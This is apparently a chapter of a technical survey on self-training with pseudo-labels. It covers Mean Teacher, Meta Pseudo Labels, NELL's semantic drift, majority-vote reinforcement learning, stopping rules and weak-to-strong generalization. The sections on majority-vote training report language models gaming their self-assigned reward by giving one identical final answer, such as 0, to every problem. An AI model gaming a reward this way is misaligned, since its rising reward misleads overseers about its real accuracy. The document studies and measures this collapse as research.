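Tarvainen and Valpola's Mean Teacher doesn't train a second model at all. Its teacher is a running average of the student's weights. After each training step $t$, the program computes

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the student's weights and $\theta'_t$ the teacher's. The student learns from the labeled images and also tries to match the teacher's probabilities on all images, with different random noise applied to each network. Tarvainen and Valpola set $\alpha$ to 0.99 early on, so that the teacher would quickly forget the student's poor first weights, and to 0.999 later.

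On the SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10, they compared this with a network that generates its own targets from its current weights.

| Error rate (%) | SVHN, 250 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 27.77 | 12.32 | 46.43 | 20.66 |
| Targets from current weights | 9.69 | 4.95 | 27.36 | 13.20 |
| Mean Teacher | 4.35 | 3.95 | 21.55 | 12.31 |

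Averaging helped most when labels were scarce. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a loop in which the teacher improves the student and the improved student improves the averaged teacher. When they broke the loop, the network learned more slowly and began to overfit earlier.

The average smooths out errors that come and go between steps and can delay new ones, but it doesn't correct errors that last, because the teacher provides no independent evidence against them. With $\alpha=0.999$, weights from more than 1,000 steps ago make up 37% of the average, and those from more than 5,000 steps ago less than 1%. If the student consistently calls long-haired cats dogs for 5,000 steps, in a training run of many tens of thousands, nearly all of the weights in the average come from a network that makes this mistake.

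### Correcting the teacher through its student

The teacher can also learn from the effect of its labels. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, trained two separate networks of the same design by alternating two steps:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabeled images, and the student makes one update on those labels.
2. The program measures the updated student's loss on a batch of human-labeled images and changes the teacher's weights in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

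In symbols, the teacher's weights $\theta_T$ minimize

$$L_{\text{labeled}}\bigl(\theta_S - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_S} L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)\bigr),$$

where $\theta_S$ holds the student's weights and $\eta$ is the size of its update. Ideally the program would train the student to completion before judging the teacher, but that would take far too long, so it looks only one update ahead. The teacher also trains on the human labels directly and on unlabeled images with UDA, the consistency method that uses soft labels. The student sees no human labels until a short final stage.

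A small test of this correction used 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, six of them labeled. A network trained on those six learned a bad boundary, and a student trained on its pseudo-labels misclassified half of the points, including some of the labeled ones. Those mistakes raise the student's loss on the labeled points, but a fixed teacher doesn't change in response. When the teacher was updated using that loss, the networks found the right boundary much more often.

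On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, the method reached 73.9% accuracy, 2.4 points above FixMatch and 5.8 above UDA alone. With all the ImageNet labels and 130 million selected unlabeled images, it reached 90.2%, a record at the time. An earlier method that kept the teacher fixed in each round had reached 88.4% with the same network design. The 90.2% run kept both the teacher and the student in memory and used 2,048 processor cores for 11 days.

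The feedback can correct only errors that affect the student's performance on the labeled images. If none of those images shows a long-haired cat, labeling long-haired cats "dog" may not measurably lower that performance, and the feedback would then not correct the teacher. In co-training, by contrast, the second view could correct the error even without a labeled long-haired cat.

### Separating the labeler within one network

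Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, made the separation inside a single network. They measure bias by the share of wrong pseudo-labels in each class, and divide it into two parts:

- Data bias is the error of a model trained on the labeled sample alone. It depends on which images people happened to label and on how the network was pretrained.
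- Training bias is the error that self-training then adds.

On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FixMatch raised the accuracy of some classes from 60% to 80% and lowered that of others from 15% to zero. The classes that improved have a data bias of 40% and a training bias of −20 points, while those that got worse have a data bias of 85% and a training bias of 15 points. An average over all classes can hide these losses.

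To reduce training bias, Chen and colleagues gave the network two output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. The main head trains only on human labels and assigns the pseudo-labels. A separate head trains only on those pseudo-labels, and the designer discards it after training. If $\psi$ stands for the shared features, $h$ for the main head and $h_p$ for the pseudo-label head, training minimizes

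$$L_{\text{labeled}}(\psi,h) + \lambda\,L_{\text{pseudo}}(\psi,h_p).$$

A wrong pseudo-label therefore never trains the head that produced it. It can still affect that head indirectly, because both heads use the same features.

To reduce data bias, they added a third head, which looks for the worst classifier that the human labels would allow. It tries to fit those labels while contradicting the main head's pseudo-labels as often as possible:

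$$h_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{h'}\;\bigl[L_{\text{pseudo}}(\psi,h') - L_{\text{labeled}}(\psi,h')\bigr]$$

The network then adjusts its features to minimize the same quantity. Suppose there is only one feature, with a labeled cat at 0 and a labeled dog at 10. The main head puts the boundary at 5, so it labels images at 4 "cat". A boundary at 3 would fit both human labels equally well but would label those images "dog". Training therefore moves the images towards 0, until no boundary that fits the human labels can easily give them a different label.

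With the worst-case head, any prediction that contradicts a pseudo-label counts as a mistake, even if the pseudo-label is wrong. If the images at 4 show dogs, this training moves them further from the correct side. The method relies on the main head being right about most of the images that the training moves.

Chen and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using CIFAR-100 and networks pretrained on ImageNet with or without its labels:

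| Accuracy (%) with 4 labels per class | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1 | 51.4 |
| Two heads that label for each other | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| Separate pseudo-label head, one layer | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Separate pseudo-label head, more layers | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| With the worst-case head | 70.4 | 68.2 |

Two heads that labeled data for each other barely improved on FixMatch. They share their features, and each still trains on labels that may be wrong. Training the labeling head without pseudo-labels helped much more, and adding the worst-case head brought the largest gain. Average accuracy on each network's 20 worst classes was 1.0% for FixMatch and 34.5% for the full method.

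Over 11 image tasks with the first kind of pretraining, the full method averaged 71.1%, compared with 59.3% for FixMatch, 65.4% for FlexMatch and 66.9% for Wang and colleagues' correction for skewed labels. Chen and colleagues report the 11.8-point gain over FixMatch as 19.9% because they use relative percentages. The gains were smaller without pretraining. Over four collections, adding the method raised FixMatch's average from 75.4% to 78.3% and FlexMatch's from 78.8% to 83.6%.

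Tarvainen and Valpola had tried something similar five years earlier, with less success. They gave Mean Teacher one output for classification and another for matching the teacher, and varied how closely the two had to agree. Accuracy fell when the outputs were allowed to differ too much. They trained a small network from scratch, while most of Chen and colleagues' gains came with pretrained features. Such features may allow a head trained on a few human labels to assign much better labels. Separate heads are therefore more promising for a pretrained network than for one trained from scratch.

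### Majority votes from one language model

A single language model can easily stand in for many labelers by answering the same question several times, with the most common answer used as the label. But all the votes come from one model, so their errors may be strongly correlated. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, more attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote.

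*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) tested training a model on such majorities. The teacher was the model itself, shown one of its own solutions that had reached the most common answer. Accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose at first and then fell sharply. In a diagnostic run, the researchers used the true answers to remove wrong majorities, which stopped the errors from feeding back into training. Accuracy still fell, but more gradually, in a version that used no true answers and also learned from the contrast with minority solutions.

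## Detecting drift and collapse, and deciding when to stop

Training a model on its own majority answers can improve it for a while and then make it worse, so anyone who does this needs to notice when the decline starts. Researchers first encountered this problem in programs that build word lists, where people can easily see the damage by reading the lists.

### Word lists that change their meaning

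Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, started with a few words from a category, such as locations. Their program looked for phrases that often surround those words, used the phrases to find more words, and used the new words to find more phrases. It added every word that a chosen phrase found, so a few wrong words could quickly spoil a list. If a phrase finds dates as well as locations, the program adds the dates to the list and then becomes more likely to choose other phrases that find dates.

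As a remedy, they kept only the five new words from each run that the largest number of different phrases had found. The program discarded the rest and started again from the slightly longer list.

Curran, Murphy and Scholz (2007), in *Minimising Semantic Drift with Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, studied the gradual change in a list's meaning, which they called semantic drift. A list of women's names can drift once it contains "Rose" and "Iris", because these words also appear in phrases about flowers, which then lead to "tulip" being added. Their program grows many lists at once and allows each word on only one. If a word qualifies for two lists in the same round, it is added to neither. A list of flowers therefore helps keep flower words off the list of names, but someone has to think of adding it.

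### NELL, a program that kept reading the web

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which applied the same idea to hundreds of thousands of facts. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It read web pages, proposed new facts, added the best-supported ones to its knowledge base, and retrained on the result. This version never removed a fact from the knowledge base once it had been added.

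After 67 days, NELL held 242,453 facts, and people who checked a sample judged about 74% of them correct. The overall figure hides a steady decline in the quality of new facts:

| Rounds of learning | Correct among the facts added (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 90 |
| 23 to 44 | 71 |
| 45 to 66 | 57 |

Feedback from wrong facts probably explains only part of this decline. Some categories also run out of members. Once a program has found every country, anything else it adds to the list must be wrong, even if all its earlier entries were correct.

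Lohr (2010) reported a clear case of feedback in the New York Times article *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself*. NELL had correctly listed pies, breads and cakes as baked goods, but then it added "Internet cookies". It had found the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it found "I deleted my files", it added files too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, called the result an avalanche of mistakes.

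Carlson and colleagues slowed the drift by coupling the categories. NELL would not add a city to a category that excludes cities, and it accepted a relation only if both of its members were of the right type. To record where a company has its headquarters, for example, it needed evidence that one name referred to a company and the other to a place. NELL also gave priority to facts that several of its components had proposed independently, such as one that read sentences and another that extracted lists and tables from web pages.

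During the 67-day run, a person also spent a few minutes at a time approving or rejecting the general rules NELL had inferred from its facts. Later, according to Lohr, the team found that NELL was doing poorly on about a quarter of its categories and relations, and began to scan each one for about five minutes every two weeks and correct the obvious errors. Such brief checks can work because an early correction, such as removing "Internet cookies", prevents the errors that would have followed from it.

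### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A language model trained on its own majority answers goes through a much faster version of this loop. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts with an above-average reward more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. Majority-vote training needs no known answers:

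1. Take a batch of problems and have the model write several solutions to each.
2. Use the most common final answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model, then repeat with new problems and new votes.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the effect on a single problem with two possible answers. Suppose the model gives answer A with probability $p$, and three attempts decide the vote. An attempt that ends in A earns the reward unless both of the others end in B, so its chance is $1-(1-p)^2$. For an attempt that ends in B, the chance is $1-p^2$. The difference between the two is $2p-1$, and the average push on the model's score for A is

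$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

At $p=0.6$, an A earns the reward 84% of the time and a B 64% of the time, so the push towards A is $0.24 \times 0.20 = 0.048$. At $p=0.4$, the push towards B is equally strong. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give whichever answer it already prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

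This explains how a model becomes certain of its wrong answers, but not how it could get worse on problems it usually solves, where sharpening should help.

### Early gains, then one answer for every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, on three collections of problems. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with each collection. With two of them, it essentially matched the best results of training with true answers.

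The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept improving gradually. The same decline appeared on an easier collection of 12,000 problems after more than two passes through it.

As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every problem. This strategy is ideal for earning the reward, because attempts that always end in the same answer always agree. Shafayat and colleagues point out that we should expect training to lead to this strategy eventually, especially if it is easier to learn than mathematics.

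*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a time, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, it was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. It correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

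The model could evidently still do the calculations. Training had changed the last step, which was the only part that affected the reward.

Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting without collapsing. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, had failed with majority-vote rewards, but it improved when they first trained it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. Training it on the final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

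### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

Training on more problems seems to make collapse more likely, even though a single answer is less likely to suit many different problems. Ding cites *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), in which training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently raised the reward but lowered accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. They suggest that with so few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each one, all its attempts agree, and training has nothing left to change.

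Ding attributes the effect of training set size to parameters that the problems share. Some of a network's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others, such as a general bias towards answering 0, affect them all. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters receive a $1/N$ share of the training, while the shared parameters receive all of it. While the model's confidence in most answers is low, a small accidental bias makes its favored answer win more votes, which strengthens the bias. Once the model's confidence in an answer is high, a small bias no longer changes the vote. A larger training set delays that point, which gives the bias more time to grow.

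In Ding's simplified model, collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared bias, $F_0$ is the push at the model's starting confidence, and $F^* = 0.096$ is the push's maximum value. Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, $F_0$ is 0.058 and the formula gives a critical number of about 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. The simulated critical number was 189 at a starting confidence of 54% and 8,740 at 75%. Above 79%, the simulated models never collapsed.

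Ding then tested the cause in a small neural network whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. In one version, the network's score was its output for the digits as given minus its output with the two halves swapped. This subtraction cancels any constant bias, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable bias back, collapse returned and became more frequent as the bias grew stronger.

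This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, but Ding did not test pretrained language models. Even for the small network, the formula explains the overall pattern better than it predicts individual runs. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were correct about collapse in only 71% of cases, no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse.

The theory fits a remedy that Shafayat and colleagues had already tried. They trained only on the third of the DAPO problems where the model's attempts agreed most often. Choosing these problems requires no true answers. The model collapsed much later, and its accuracy reached about the same level as when it was trained on the full collection with true answers.

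### When wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the number of wrong pseudo-labels matters much less than whether their errors have something in common. Each training update combines the effects of many problems and changes all of the model's weights. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the errors in a batch matter only if they push the weights in a common direction.

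They split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the update from true answers and a part at right angles to it. The size of this sideways part, relative to the true update, is $R$. If a wrong label contributes an error about as large as a typical correct contribution, their formula becomes

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

$B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority. The numbers $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well the errors and the correct contributions line up across problems, with 0 meaning that they have no common direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured, the sideways part has these sizes:

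| Problems per batch | Errors with no common direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors that line up as well as the correct contributions ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 35% |
| 2,560 | 8% | 31% |

Larger batches average out unrelated errors but not shared ones. The earlier distinction between scattered and systematic errors across photographs also applies across problems.

Across five language models, the majority-vote errors lined up no better than random rewards would. After a correction for the limited number of problems, the majority-vote update and the true update pointed in essentially the same direction. Wilson and colleagues then reversed 20% of the true rewards at random, which left the direction of the update intact. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on solution length, the cosine between the corrupted and true updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same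 direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was slightly negative, so the update pointed away from the correct direction.

Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance in longer training. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong. Other combinations of model and subject got worse when 50% or more were wrong. But the wrong labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the model's errors could not add new wrong labels.

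The argument for wrong votes has important limits. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates only on problems where some attempts were right and others wrong. They left out problems where every attempt failed because true answers give no training signal there, but a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer on those problems. Their training runs lasted only about 20 updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' model took hundreds to collapse. Over the nine consecutive updates that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. In Ding's theory, a shared bias starts out too small to notice.

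Even in the short runs, training with true answers worked better than training with majority votes. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. In a separate test, doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

Wrong votes do the least harm in a short run with varied problems and large batches. They are dangerous when many problems lead the model to the same mistake or when it trains on the same problems repeatedly.

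### Checking answers with tools

Running a computer program can contradict the majority of a model's answers, because the program is not prone to the same errors as the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model translate each solution into a short program and run it. If the result matched the solution's final answer, that solution counted as five votes instead of one. Suppose six attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. If the check confirms two of the three and none of the six, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 6.

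They trained small models on the test problems themselves, without using the answers:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Majority vote | With tool checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 7.7 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 32.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | 52.1 | 48.6 | 78.5 |

The result is clearest on the logic puzzles, where majority voting made the model worse, while checks by a logic solver raised its accuracy by 26 points. The gain on the competition is less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so 5 points is one and a half problems. However, tool checks beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics test, which is unlikely to be luck.

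The model that translated the solutions judged them correctly only about 73% of the time, so giving extra weight to confirmed answers worked better than discarding all the others. With an even smaller translator, the pseudo-labels were less stable than those from ordinary majority voting. The results also depended on when tools were used. When Liao and colleagues let the model use tools while solving the problems and then took a majority vote, its accuracy fell, perhaps because badly written programs introduced errors.

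When no tool can check an answer, a weaker option is to rephrase the question and see whether the answer stays the same. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that uses rephrased versions of each problem alongside the original. In experiments, the accuracy of its votes stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. This check would still miss mistakes that don't depend on the wording.

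### Buying labels for the most harmful errors

*When Self-Belief Misleads* confirms that wrong majority votes contribute to collapse over longer training runs. When the researchers removed every problem whose majority answer was wrong, performance stayed stable. This filtering requires knowing the true answer to every problem, so they looked for the problems where having the true answer would help most.

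Their measure compares the training signal from the majority answer with the signal from the true one. In this form of reinforcement learning, each attempt's signal is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. If $A$ lists these values under the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ under the majority answer, the harm is the distance

$$s = \lVert A-\tilde{A}\rVert.$$

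Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer. If three of the other four are right, $s$ is 6.0. If none is right, the true answer would give no signal, and $s$ is 3.2. A true answer is therefore more useful on a problem the model sometimes solves than on one it never solves.

The designer can't calculate $s$ before buying the answer. The researchers trained two small classifiers to estimate it from information such as the spread of answers and the length of the solutions. One classifier predicts whether the majority is right, and the other predicts $s$ for the doubtful problems. The method, called CARE, keeps the votes that look reliable, buys true answers for the doubtful problems with the highest predicted $s$, and drops the remaining problems. With true answers for 20% of the problems, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was:

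| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Getting answers for a random 20% of the problems brought no benefit, because the wrong votes on the other 80% stayed in the training data. Random selection did better when the researchers trained only on those answers. So choosing problems well and dropping doubtful votes both matter. CARE even beat a version that chose problems using the exact values of $s$ but kept all the remaining votes.

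### What the warning signs show and miss

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring a model's ability separately from the reliability of the feedback that trains it. Either can deteriorate first. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels started falling before the model's performance dropped sharply.

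Accuracy on held-out examples with true labels is the most direct sign of drift or collapse, because it measures what the designer wants. It doesn't require many labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and when the model scored best on them, it was also close to its best on all the other tests. But a small held-out set can miss a loss of accuracy in a small group or on a kind of problem that it doesn't include.

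Measuring the spread of predicted classes or final answers requires no labels. For a classifier, the designer compares the share of each predicted class with its expected share. For a language model, the designer tracks how often the most common final answer appears across different problems. If the model answered 0 to 3% of problems last week and to 40% today, something has gone wrong. Agreement between attempts at the same problem is much less informative, since it also rises in successful training. In the 30-problem experiment, the model's attempts at nearly every problem converged on a single answer to that problem, and its accuracy stayed high.

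A model can give a balanced mix of answers and still get them wrong. Ding tried to prevent collapse in the small network by rewarding it for using both answers equally often. The network did so, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it had learned a confident rule that had nothing to do with the task.

A model's confidence in its known errors shows whether they are becoming harder to correct. Arazo and colleagues' measure of certainty in errors is one version. However, average confidence can also rise because the model has corrected its less confident errors. If a model makes 100 errors, half with 50% confidence and half with 90%, the average is 70%. If training corrects all the 50% errors, the average rises to 90%, even though the model is no more confident in any remaining error. Tracking a fixed set of wrongly answered examples avoids this problem. The measure also misses new errors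 on examples the model used to get right, which account for most of the damage from collapse.

The self-assigned reward is easy to track, but it rises both when training goes well and when it collapses, so it is informative only when compared with accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' short majority-vote run, the reward exceeded the true accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start and by 15 at the end. In the run with true answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. The gap can widen while the model is still improving, so a widening gap is an early warning but not by itself a reason to stop.

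A sudden jump in the reward is more serious. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, it coincided with the fall in accuracy and a sharp increase in the trained model's difference from the original. A reward that levels off is harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues found that further training then brings little benefit, whether the model has learned something useful or has only memorized its training problems.

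### A stopping rule

Accuracy on true labels should decide when to stop, because it is the only one of these signs that can't improve while the model gets worse at the task being measured. Merialdo advised stopping as soon as a new model does worse than the last. With a small held-out set, that rule would often stop training by chance.

A better rule allows for chance by looking at individual examples. Let $L$ be the number of held-out examples that the best model so far got right and the new one gets wrong, and $W$ the number that changed the other way. If the two models are equally good, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The difference $L-W$ then averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L+W}$. The designer should stop when the loss is more than twice that:

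$$L-W > 2\sqrt{L+W}$$

Suppose the new model loses 12 of 174 held-out problems and gains 6. The net loss of 6 is below the limit of 8.5, so training continues. If it loses 24 and gains 7, the net loss of 17 exceeds the limit of 11.1, and training stops. With only 50 problems, the same decline of about 10 percentage points might consist of 7 losses and 2 gains. The rule would miss it because the net loss of 5 is below the limit of 6.

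In practice, the procedure is:

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of labeled examples, and a separate sample for the final evaluation.
2. Save the model at regular intervals and test each saved version on the first sample.
3. Test immediately if the self-assigned reward jumps or one answer starts to spread across unrelated problems.
4. Stop when the inequality holds, or when several tests in a row have brought no new best result.
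5. Go back to the version with the best result, and measure its accuracy on the second sample.

The second sample is necessary because luck usually accounts for part of the best score among many versions. The same luck makes later versions look worse than they are, so the rule will sometimes stop training too early. This does little harm, since the designer can resume from a saved version. Stopping late also does little harm during training, because it wastes computing time but doesn't destroy the best model. If a particular group of examples matters, it needs its own sample and test.

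A system like NELL needs a different rule, because people may already be using the facts it has added. Suppose a correct fact is worth $v$ and a wrong one does harm $c$. If a share $q$ of the new facts is correct, adding them is worthwhile only while $qv > (1-q)c$, or

$$q > \frac{c}{c+v}.$$

If a wrong fact does as much harm as a correct one does good, new facts are worth adding only while more than 50% of them are correct. By that standard, even the facts NELL added in its last period, 57% of which were correct, were just worth keeping. If a wrong fact does three times as much harm, perhaps because it leads to further errors, the threshold rises to 75%. Only 71% of the facts NELL added in its second period were correct, so under this threshold it should have stopped adding facts, or asked for corrections, before that period ended. The average over all the facts it had added would have fallen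 below 75% later, because the accurate early facts kept it high.

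## Strong students that copy a weak supervisor's errors

A stopping rule works only if someone can supply true labels. People may be unable to do that for the output of AI systems more capable than they are, such as a million lines of complicated code. They would have to train such a system on labels that are sometimes wrong, and it might learn to repeat their mistakes instead of doing the task as well as it could.

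In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this problem by using a small language model in place of human supervisors. They tested whether a much larger model, trained only on the small model's labels, could become more accurate than the small one. This differs from plain self-training because the teacher and student are different models and the student is stronger, but the student still trains on labels that nobody has checked.

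### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they did the following:

1. Fine-tune a small model (train it further on the task) with true labels for half of the examples. They call this model the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
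3. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune the larger model on true labels as well. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

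In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of ImageNet pictures right. The students were DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. One reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or 58%. A larger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or 42%. The larger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because training on AlexNet's labels achieved a smaller share of its possible gain over AlexNet.

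In the main experiments, students almost always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was usually only about 10%. This result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

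### How students came to copy mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that perfectly fits its labels reproduces the supervisor, including its mistakes, so its PGR is zero. Burns and colleagues saw students move toward this result. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. Since no example had been repeated, the student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels through repetition.

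Stopping training earlier would have avoided some of the damage. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping based on held-out labels from the supervisor gave about a third of that improvement. Burns and colleagues call the first rule cheating because it uses true labels, which the experiment assumes are unavailable.

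They measured copying by agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. High agreement can be good or bad, depending on whether the supervisor is right. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share $w$ of yes/no questions and the student copies a share $b$ of those mistakes. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, the student is right only if it disagrees. Therefore

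$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = w(1-b) - wb = w(1-2b).$$

A student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with its supervisor only if it copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. But a student that copies more than half can still be more accurate than its supervisor. For example, if the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student repeats 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the student agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time and is 78.5% accurate.

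In the experiments, the students' agreement with their supervisor was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, which was surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit during brief fine-tuning.

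### Errors that are easy to reproduce

They then tested what happens when copying is easy by training simple linear classifiers on the numerical features that a language model computes for science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could match its supervisor exactly by ignoring the features the supervisor didn't use. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labeled 13,000 more.

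The students hardly improved on these supervisors. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, students became far more accurate than their labels. They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly changing some labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the changes. Like the student in the cats-and-dogs example, this student had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

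Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case with language models by including the supervisor's answer in the text of every question. The student then only had to repeat that answer, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Future models might be in a similar position if they can predict very accurately what people will say. The small models' errors were probably harder to predict than people's, so the main experiments may understate the risk of copying.

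### Trading one kind of error for another

To let the student overrule its supervisor, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards confidence in the student's own answers. For a yes/no question, let $p$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $q$ the supervisor's. The auxiliary confidence loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p,q) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p,\hat{p}),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target. The hardened answer $\hat{p}$ is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The program moves the threshold so that half of each batch passes, which assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

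The second term is self-training, because $\hat{p}$ is a hard pseudo-label that the student assigns to itself. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into one:

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p,\;(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\hat{p}\bigr)$$

Suppose a large student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the supervisor gives it 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.80$, so training makes the student more confident in "yes" although the supervisor favors "no". If the student had given "yes" 0.4, the target would have been 0.05. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the target always favors the answer the student already gives. The supervisor's label can limit the student's confidence, but it can reverse the answer only through training on other questions.

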